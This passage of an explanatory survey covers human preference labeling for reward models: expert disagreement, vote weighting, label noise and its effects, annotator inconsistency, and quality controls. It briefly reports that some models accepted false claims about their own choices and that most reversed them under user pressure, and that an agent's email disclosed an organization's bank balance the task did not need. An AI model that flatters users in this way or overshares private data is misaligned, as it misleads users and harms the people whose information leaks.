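The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of what an AI can do. Interviews showed that they used different standards. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another thought a response only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8.

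They also approached the task differently. The more lenient psychiatrist first asked whether a response could hurt someone. The stricter one stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that the AI knows little about the user's circumstances. The third cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold response could make someone close the chat and not try again.

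If one psychiatrist gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, which neither considers correct. Jafari and colleagues argue that more training wouldn't fix the disagreement, since agreement might require a psychiatrist to give up a reasonable clinical view. One of them said there is no objective test for a good response.

A developer could still write a rule requiring responses to say they come from an AI. All three psychiatrists could then agree on whether a response followed the rule, while disagreeing about whether it was a good rule.

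The numbers may overstate how much psychiatrists would disagree in pairwise comparisons. This form of the ICC treats one person's consistently lower scores as disagreement, but a comparison records only which response each person prefers. The psychiatrist who gave almost everything a 2 for boundaries would usually have called a tie rather than contradicted the others. The researchers collected only ratings, so they couldn't test this.

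Raters also disagreed more on some dangerous topics. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for responses that risked punishing behavior linked to ADHD. The paper's abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most contested category, but its results show marginally more disagreement on responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

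The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can show that experts disagree in this way but not how often they do. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so it isn't clear how consistent each one's ratings were.

### Majority vote and weighted votes

Developers often combine several labels by majority vote, which works well if most annotators can answer the question. If each of three annotators has an 80% chance of choosing the right response, their majority is right 90% of the time. In the earlier ibuprofen example, each annotator had only a 30% chance of choosing B. More votes would then make the label less accurate, since a majority of three would be right 22% of the time and a majority of nine only 10%.

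For the question about the father's car keys, a vote measures which view is more common among the labelers. The dataset then records that view as the winner without showing that anyone disagreed, so the developer discards the minority's labels after paying for them.

One alternative is to give more weight to reliable annotators. Suppose three pharmacists choose response B, seven other annotators choose response A, and the developer knows how accurate each group is on drug questions. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the best weight for a vote is ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the annotator's chance of being right. If *p* is 0.95 for the pharmacists and 0.60 for the others, each pharmacist's vote gets a weight of 2.9 and each other vote gets 0.4. Response B then wins by 8.8 to 2.8.

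Developers rarely know these accuracies, so researchers have designed programs that estimate them. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do so while training the language model. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\tilde y = y \mid x, i) = e_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-e_i}{K}$$

Here *ỹ* is the label that annotator *i* gave to item *x*, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *P*θ is the model's prediction. The reliability *e*ᵢ ranges from 0 for an annotator who only guesses to 1 for one who never guesses. Training adjusts the reliabilities and the model together.

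An annotator's reliability can make a large difference to the effect of a single label. Suppose there are two possible labels, A and B, and the model gives A a 31% chance. A vote for A from an annotator with reliability 0.9 pushes that chance up about 13 times as hard as the same vote from an annotator with reliability 0.1.

On three datasets with annotators of widely varying quality, the method outperformed all the alternatives, including majority vote, and beat the best of them by an average of 2.9 percentage points. But the researchers formed the pools from the annotators who agreed most and least with the known answers, so the gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool. The datasets also contained classification tasks, such as spotting personal attacks, rather than preference pairs.

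The program isn't given the right answers, so it has to infer which annotators are reliable from patterns in the labels. If most annotators share the same false belief about ibuprofen, the pharmacists could look like the unreliable ones. The researchers simulated annotators who made predictable mistakes, but each annotator had a different pattern of mistakes. To protect against shared mistakes, a developer would need test questions with known answers or annotators with verified qualifications, and both cost money.

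Weighting also assumes that every item has one correct label. If it were applied to the psychiatrists' labels, it might treat the strictest psychiatrist as a poor annotator. The model would then learn the other two psychiatrists' approach to mental health, although nobody had decided that it was better.

### Keeping every annotator's label

A developer can avoid choosing a winner too early by keeping all the labels, most simply by using each one as a separate training example. From the seven-to-three ibuprofen vote, the Bradley-Terry model can then learn that 70% of labelers prefer A, instead of learning that A is the only valid choice.

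Zhang and colleagues tried this and found it wasn't enough. On MultiPref, the reward model became less confident even about pairs on which annotators agreed, with its average prediction for the preferred response falling from 79% to 67%. It still did no better than chance at distinguishing divisive pairs from agreed ones.

Part of the problem is that a single score can't distinguish between two responses that everybody finds equally good and two that divide people. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a range of opinions. For each response it produces a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much annotators' opinions vary. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution:

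$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for the fact that an annotator who likes one response will often like a similar one. In training, a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 in either direction means one response is significantly better.

Suppose the two explanations of compound interest have the same mean score. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will, while 23% will strongly prefer the first explanation and another 23% the second. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

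This method predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model and was better at identifying divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one that annotators agreed on, it identified the divisive one about 62% of the time for MultiPref and 58% for HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy may help a developer choose pairs to review, but it isn't high enough to justify removing pairs automatically.

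Keeping every label is expensive because it requires several annotators per item. At a fixed price per label, a developer who hires four people for each comparison can cover only a quarter as many comparisons on the same budget. The developer also still has to decide what the policy should write when annotators disagree. For the compound interest prompt, the developer could train it to ask about the user's level. For the car keys, it could be trained to explain both views, but explaining both views is also a choice about values.

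Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they label anything, then storing that description with their labels. A crisis line could then give more weight to labels from psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general chat model have no obvious approach to favor, because they don't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

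None of this is possible if developers discard the individual labels. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 included only combined labels until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones. Research papers often leave out relevant details too. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information about annotation from 1,603 papers on language processing. Many didn't report how annotators were trained, how often they agreed or how the researchers settled disagreements.

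### Writing the criteria down

A rubric is an expert's list of what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. Other people or models check each response against the list. The table shows an invented rubric that a pharmacist might write for the ibuprofen question, with scores for responses A (friendly and false), B (curt and true) and E (A with its error corrected).

| Criterion | Points | A | B | E |
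|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that the combination can harm the kidneys | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains who is most at risk | +3 | No | No | No |
| Gives sound advice on taking ibuprofen | +2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says the two drugs are safe together | −9 | Yes | No | No |
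| Total | | −7 | 14 | 16 |

An annotator who has never heard of the interaction can fill in this table correctly. The pharmacist does the difficult work once, and others can then score any number of responses. A developer can turn the totals into preference pairs or use them directly as rewards.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test medical responses, uses rubrics of this kind. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value and a record of whether the response met it. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks the responses against them.

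The most obvious drawback is the amount of writing experts have to do. Somebody also has to decide how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench because people set its criteria and weights by hand without a clear reason for ranking one above another. It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. But no guideline can settle how many points to give for respecting the father's wishes in the question about his car keys. The rubric's author has to decide, and other people can then read that decision and object to it.

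A rubric also covers only what its author anticipated. A response that gave the correct warning and then recommended a dangerous dose of ibuprofen would still earn 14 points under the example rubric.

Physicians don't always agree on whether a response meets a criterion, either. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each combination of response and criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin.

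Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The psychiatrists, by contrast, differed greatly in how strict they were overall. A yes-or-no question about one criterion may leave less room for personal standards than a 1-to-5 score for empathy, though mental health may also be a more contested subject.

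Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less about cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, so they could have missed a real effect.

Missing information mattered more, as the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when it had no such uncertainty. Questions with no clear answer in medicine produced no more disagreement than usual. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by telling annotators more about the user, such as the age of the person asking about compound interest. The gain would probably be modest, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

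## Unstable, careless and machine-written labels

Some labels have little or no judgment behind them. An annotator may have picked response A because the screen required a choice, clicked at random to finish sooner, or pasted both responses into a chatbot and copied its verdict. In the dataset, these labels look the same as careful ones, such as those from two physicians who each thought a response through and still disagreed.

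### Defending a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of their own preferences. Fifty people on the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one response and asked them to explain their choice. Four of those pages showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

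In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants didn't object. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate of 87%. One of Wu's examples asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

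The written reasons suggest that fewer people were fooled than the 91% implies.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly argued for a response they had rejected. People whose reasons fit their real choice may have written from memory without rereading the page. Language models did most of this sorting, so the shares are approximate.

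The page also showed only one response, while professional annotation platforms often keep both on screen. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses, so the recorded choice is still the annotator's own. The experiment shows that many people can justify either response in writing, but it doesn't measure how many of the original choices were arbitrary.

### Asking the same person twice

A more direct test is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of responses again. The questions came from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess what the user had wanted. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when "slightly better", though with so few pairs that difference could be chance. A switch to "about the same"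 also counted as a change, so some of the remaining 32% may not have been reversals.

Suppose a person has a usual preference for each pair and follows it with probability *a* every time. Two independent choices then match with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

A match rate of 68% corresponds to *a* = 0.8. In this simple model, which ignores ties, one label in five contradicts the annotator's own usual preference.

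Some tasks produce steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on form, on meaning and overall, using a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again much later, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This is a looser standard than requiring them to pick the same winner, because a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

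### How wrong labels affect the reward model

Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer response B, and a share *s* of all labels get swapped at random. The share of labels favoring B becomes

$$q = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q-\tfrac12 = (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If fewer than half the labels are swapped, the same answer keeps its majority, but by a smaller margin. In the earlier example, where nine in ten annotators were informed, the reward model scored B about 2.2 higher. Swapping 20% of the labels lowers B's share from 90% to 74% and reduces its lead to about 1.05, so B still scores higher, but by less than half as much.

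Wu found this pattern in trained models. Wu trained an 86-million-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter one on Anthropic's data with up to half the labels swapped, and measured the reward margin, the preferred response's average lead over the other on test pairs. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's margin, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

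A smaller margin does no harm by itself. If every score halves and the developer also halves β, the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy stays the same. The ranking also changes, which is a larger worry. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model and the original model ranked 11% of test pairs differently. Accuracy barely changed because the new rankings corrected nearly as many mistakes as they introduced.

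Scores also correlated more strongly with response length as more labels were swapped. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about which response was better, yet score and length still had a rank correlation of 0.39. The model couldn't have learned a preference for length from those labels, so the preference presumably came from the network itself.

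Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The more labels had been swapped, the less this selection helped, and at 50% it did no better than picking at random. However, the reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks, so the test measured how much the other models differed from that one. People might have ranked the responses differently.

Studies of label noise can seem to conflict because "50% noise" has two meanings. *PaTaRM* (2025) reversed half the labels, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance, as the formula predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels with random ones, so only about a quarter of all labels were reversed. The average score on the original RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757.

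Large errors get into real datasets. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

Wu's thresholds may not apply to commercial reward models, which typically have at least 7 billion parameters. The larger of the two models tolerated twice as many swaps, but two models with different designs are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic's data contained errors before Wu swapped any labels, so the true share of wrong labels was higher than 16% or 33%.

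### Errors on close pairs

Real labeling errors probably cluster on hard comparisons, whereas random swaps spread errors evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* simulates annotator errors by making labels on close comparisons the most likely to flip.

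Labels on close pairs are also easier to reverse. Suppose a bias toward long responses lowers the better response's share of the vote by 8 percentage points. A response with 90% support drops to 82% and still wins, but one with 55% support drops to 47% and loses.

Wu compared the two cases by reversing the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models, while reversing the clear ones left most of it. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were reversed and on 23% when the clear ones were.

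Wu's explanation is that the model learns disproportionately from close pairs. Labels change the scores least when the model already predicts them. A correct label to which the model gives a 95% probability has a pull of only 0.05 on the scores, compared with 0.5 for a label on an even pair. Losing the correct labels on close pairs therefore removes much of the useful training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on the clear pair would have a pull of 0.95.

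The experiment also exaggerates the effect of carelessness, because Wu reversed every close pair, while someone guessing would get only about half of them wrong.

If half the annotators know that ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, the vote on responses A and B could be nearly even, and a few careless clicks could determine whether the reward model scores the false answer higher.

### Answers without an opinion

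In survey research, a non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question. In one classic finding, people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked about the same political issue at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels may be non-attitudes too. An annotator who has never heard of lisinopril has no view on whether it interacts with ibuprofen, but still has to choose a response.

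To look for such labels, the researchers used two datasets with ratings on 100-point scales. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. They found cases where one annotator had rated two very similar items, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The ratings were inconsistent in 20% of the cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

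Some of the differences in ratings are hard to defend. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Other differences may be reasonable. The PluriHarms analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. For the three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The ratings were also of single items, and the paper acknowledges that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

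For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, so removing inconsistent annotators made the verdicts stricter.

The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily better. Somebody who rates almost everything above 90 can't give two similar prompts very different scores, so part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the scale. Filtering would then favor people who use only the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their filter improves a reward model.

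Removing careless annotators is not enough to fix inconsistent labels. The inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of them.

### Could working conditions shift the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress might change what annotators prefer. People who spend weeks reading distressing material might come to favor responses that offer immediate comfort. The paper outlines a plan for testing this hypothesis but has no direct evidence that strain affects preference labels. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation.

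Their calculation shows why such an effect would be hard to remove. If a share *f* of labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall vote moves by *f*δ. With illustrative values of 0.2 for *f* and 0.15 for δ, an even vote becomes 53 to 47, which puts the comforting response 0.12 ahead in score. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of writing it by about 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help, and annotators who shared the shift would agree with one another.

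The proposed audit would look for preferences that drift during a work session or after a run of distressing prompts. If labels stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines, that would count against the hypothesis. The most direct tests need individual labelers' work histories, which only developers and their suppliers have.

### Contractors who use AI or sabotage the work

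*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on September 22, 2026, describes contractors losing their jobs for using AI on OpenAI projects. The article draws on internal documents and accounts from three contractors who worked on various projects. One admitted using AI and provided what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said "tons" of people had been caught, but the article gives no count.

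Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The people who check contractors' work have instructions not to use AI detectors, which one document describes as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work, and judge the overall pattern.

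A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. This one anonymous account doesn't establish that the person sabotaged OpenAI's data in particular.

If one annotator in ten always clicks at random, about 5% of all labels are wrong, and the formula for swapped labels implies that majorities shrink by 10%. If that annotator instead always picks the response others would reject, about 10% of labels are wrong and majorities shrink by 20%.

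Copying a language model's choice is harder to assess, because that choice may be better than the annotator's own. But the developer has paid for a human judgment and may treat the label as independent evidence. If three annotators copy the same chatbot's choice on the ibuprofen pair, their three votes amount to one opinion.

Models can also abandon their choices. Wu told 15 models, including older ones such as GPT-4o mini, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When the user instead said that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

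### What quality controls can catch

The table shows which problems each common control is likely to reveal, if the developer collects enough labels from each person.

| Control | Unstable preferences | Random clicks | Copying a model | Picking the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Items with known answers | Rarely | Yes | If the model is wrong | Yes |
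| Second reviewers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Written reasons | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Models of reliability | Sometimes | Yes | If designed for it | Yes |

Repeated items measure only consistency, so an annotator who picks the worse response both times passes. Reversing the order of the responses also exposes people who always click on the left. But low consistency on close pairs may only mean that the responses are equally good, and a developer who fires people for it could lose careful annotators.

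Items with known answers must be clear enough for a careful person to get right, which makes them poor tests of judgment on close pairs. They also miss occasional carelessness. An annotator who guesses on one item in five will still get 90% of clear two-way comparisons right, and has a 93% chance of getting at least eight out of ten. Some developers, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, include pairs of identical responses, which any attentive annotator should recognize.

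A second reviewer can notice when an annotator chose an obviously bad response. But when the two responses are close in quality, the reviewer can't tell from a disagreement whether the annotator was careless or had a different view. The reviewer may also share the annotator's false beliefs, or use AI too.

Project Lily requires written reasons, which give reviewers more to examine than a click. If someone praises response A for saying there is "no known interaction", a pharmacist can see the factual mistake and correct it. But the choice-blindness experiment suggests that a plausible reason is weak evidence of a stable preference. The reasons people gave after unnoticed swaps were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. A chatbot can also write a reason in seconds.

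Models of reliability use patterns across many labels. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) presents one for ordinary chatbot users, who choose their own prompts and can't be expected to repeat comparisons or answer test questions. Each user compares responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Like *REALM*, the method treats each label as a mixture of a real judgment and a random guess. If fully attentive users pick the stronger model's response 74% of the time, a half-attentive user picks it 62% of the time and someone clicking at random picks it 50%. Over 50 comparisons, chance typically moves a user's share by about 7 points, so the developer needs many labels from each user to tell attentive users from careless ones.

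In the main tests, keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by 1 to 6 percentage points. But a reward model simulated the users under the same assumptions as the method. When both responses came from the same model, the filter didn't help, because attentive and careless users were equally likely to pick either side. Real users who prefer the weaker model's style would also look careless.

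AI detectors work on text, so they can't tell whether an annotator who only picks A or B copied the choice from a language model. To detect such copying, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have a language model label the same items in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They then measure how well annotators agree with each other beyond what the model's labels explain.

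For example, take only the items where the language model chose A, and suppose other annotators chose A on 60% of them. An annotator who copies the model always chooses A, so they match another annotator's label 60% of the time, whether the two labels come from the same item or from different items. Their score is the difference, 60 − 60 = 0. A careful annotator who also chooses A 60% of the time might match others on 80% of shared items but would match only 52% of the time across different items, for a score of 80 − 52 = 28.

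The method can identify people who copy a model or answer at random, at least in simulations that added such cheaters to real datasets. It works best when the developer's model resembles the one the cheaters used. It doesn't reliably catch people who form their own judgment and then decide when to replace it with the model's. Like *REALM*, it can't detect a false belief that most annotators share.

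## The same effort spent on different tasks

Quality controls can make annotators more careful, but what a careful annotator contributes in an hour still depends on the task. Comparing existing datasets doesn't reliably show which task works best, because their prompts, responses and annotators usually differ too. A few experiments have held some of these constant.

### Marking spans while choosing

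CH-Wang and colleagues, who had a model revise its own responses using annotators' marks, also timed the annotators. Four people read pairs of long responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to difficult questions about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. They took 419 seconds on average to choose the better response, and 455 seconds when they also marked spans and ticked reasons. The increase was only 9%, probably because reading and weighing the responses took most of the time in both cases.

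Choosing between two responses yields one training pair, but marking disliked spans in them yields more. This is because Llama fixed one disliked span at a time, and each new version was paired with the one before it. With an average of 4.7 disliked spans per response, two responses give about nine pairs.

The researchers had 277 annotated responses. They trained Llama on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the resulting models' responses to 40 new prompts. Elo ratings summarize the results. They use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, so that a model rated *R*ᵢ beats one rated *R*ⱼ with probability

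$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | | 1383 | 1355 |
| Revised responses, by imitation only | | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit over the original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrite over the original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
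| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169 points between choices and stepwise edits correspond to a 73% win rate. But people made only 263 judgments across all seven models, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or win rates of 51% to 81%. The advantage of stepwise edits over full rewrites is well within the margin of error. The model judge's 2,898 comparisons showed a larger gap between choices and rewrites, though its judgments may not match people's preferences.

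The researchers matched most of the methods by number of pairs, not by annotators' time. Marking two responses takes 455 seconds and yields two full rewrites, so 277 rewrites take about 17.5 hours. Annotators could make only about 150 plain choices in that time, so matching by time would have left the comparison method with less data.

The models trained on rewrites had another advantage, because they had already been trained to imitate the fully revised responses before training on pairs, while the comparison model started from the original Llama. Imitation alone didn't improve Llama's rating, so it probably doesn't explain the gap, but it may have made the later training more effective.

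It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the annotators. Llama wrote the revisions, so the experiment doesn't test rewriting by hand. The researchers didn't have Llama revise its responses without any marks, which might have improved them too. If annotators miss an error, such as the false claim in the ibuprofen example, the revised versions will probably keep it.

CH-Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would improve today's leading models, which are far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter Llama they used.

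### Scoring responses one at a time

Annotators can also score each response by itself, as they do in Project Lily. Developers usually train on comparisons instead, partly because they expect people to compare responses more consistently than they score them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested that expectation in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. The students scored every response from 1 to 5. At a different time, they chose the response they preferred in each pair or indicated no preference. Two students judged each item.

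Neither task produced clearly better agreement. The two students agreed on 59% of pairs when they chose the better answer, and on 54% when the researchers determined the winner from the students' scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.38.

The tasks produced different labels, even from the same person. Students chose the answer they had scored higher only 60% of the time. Students also disagreed sharply with each other on mostly different pairs in the two tasks, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends largely on the task and who does it.

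That conclusion may be too strong. Nobody did the same task twice, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency. With only two students per item, chance also strongly affects which items look ambiguous. Two other students might have disagreed about different items even in the same task.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a much closer match between scores and choices. Nvidia's annotators scored both responses for qualities such as helpfulness, then chose one, said how much better it was and explained why. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, compared with 0.55 for the students. Nvidia's annotators had just given their scores and may have wanted their choices to fit them. Nvidia also averaged the three most similar labels for each item, which removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

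When two responses had the same score on the five-point helpfulness scale, annotators still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Direct comparison can therefore pick up differences that the scale misses.

### Training on scores, choices or reasons

Wang and colleagues used these labels to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. The results date from October 2024, when the project's best model led the benchmark's public ranking, so only the differences between the scores still matter.

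| Labels used in training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Choices stated in words, without reasons | 90.0 |
| Written reasons followed by the choice | 88.1 |

Scores and choices worked about equally well once training accounted for the strength of the choices. Combining them worked slightly better, probably because each contained information the other lacked.

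The weighted version multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference, *m*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Unlike Meta's margin, this weighting doesn't require the scores to be any particular distance apart.

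This weighting could change the result of the seven-to-three vote for response A. If the seven annotators thought A was slightly better, while the three pharmacists thought the correct response, B, was much better, the weighted vote would be 9 to 7 for B. A reward model trained on the separate labels would then put B ahead by ln(9/7), or 0.25, instead of A by 0.85. But confident annotators get more influence whether or not their confidence is justified. Three annotators who were sure of a false claim would have as much influence as the pharmacists.

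Training the reward model on written reasons made it worse. The researchers trained it to write a comparison of the two responses and then name the winner. Part of the drop came from this format, since a model that named the winner without giving reasons scored only 90.0. The researchers suspect that a model learns why people prefer a response more effectively from their choices than from imitating their explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, that the explanations had no fixed structure, and that more structured reasons might work better.

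A model trained on scores can predict that a response is "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard everything below that level. This benchmark doesn't measure that practical advantage. A model trained on choices produces scores with no fixed meaning, and on the benchmark the best such model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

### What each task costs and records

How long a comparison takes depends heavily on the responses. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At the $50 an hour reported for Project Lily, the long comparisons that CH-Wang and colleagues collected would cost about $5.80 each, or $6.30 with marked spans.

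| | Choosing the better response | Rewriting a weak response | Marking false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the annotator must know | Which response is better overall | What is wrong and what is true instead | Which statements are false or unsupported |
| Time per item | From 10 seconds to about 7 minutes | No directly comparable figure | About 36 seconds on top of choosing, for marking dislikes in two long responses |
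| What the label fixes | The winner of this pair | A specific change that counts as an improvement | The location of the error |
| What it leaves open | The reason, and whether either response is true | How much the change matters | The correct statement, and which response is better overall |
| Typical failure | A fluent falsehood wins | The editor removes the error without supplying the missing fact | The annotator misses the error, or the policy learns to say less |

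The 36 seconds cover marking what annotators happened to dislike, but not checking facts, which would take much longer. Marking is quick only when the annotator has already found the fault.

This suggests combining the tasks in sequence. An annotator who has read two responses closely enough to choose between them can also mark the errors they noticed. The developer can then pay someone who knows the subject to correct only the marked responses. How well this works depends on how many errors the annotator catches.

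### Three labels for one leaked bank balance

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected a choice, flags and a written reason for the same responses. They studied AI agents, which can read a user's email and files and act on the user's behalf. In one invented scenario, an outreach manager asks an agent to email a funder to request a $12,500 grant, using budget figures from the organization's bank records. GPT-5.5's email also disclosed the organization's checking balance, which the funder didn't need.

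For each scenario, annotators read two messages. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required, then chose the better one and explained their decision. They saw a list of the facts in each message, with no judgments attached, only after they had answered. They could then revise their answers. The final dataset has 1,350 pairs and 3,516 sets of labels from 599 people.

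The annotators agreed about equally often on all three kinds of label, but the figures corrected for chance differ greatly.

| Label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Leaks sensitive information | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Omits something needed | 75.8% | 0.12 |

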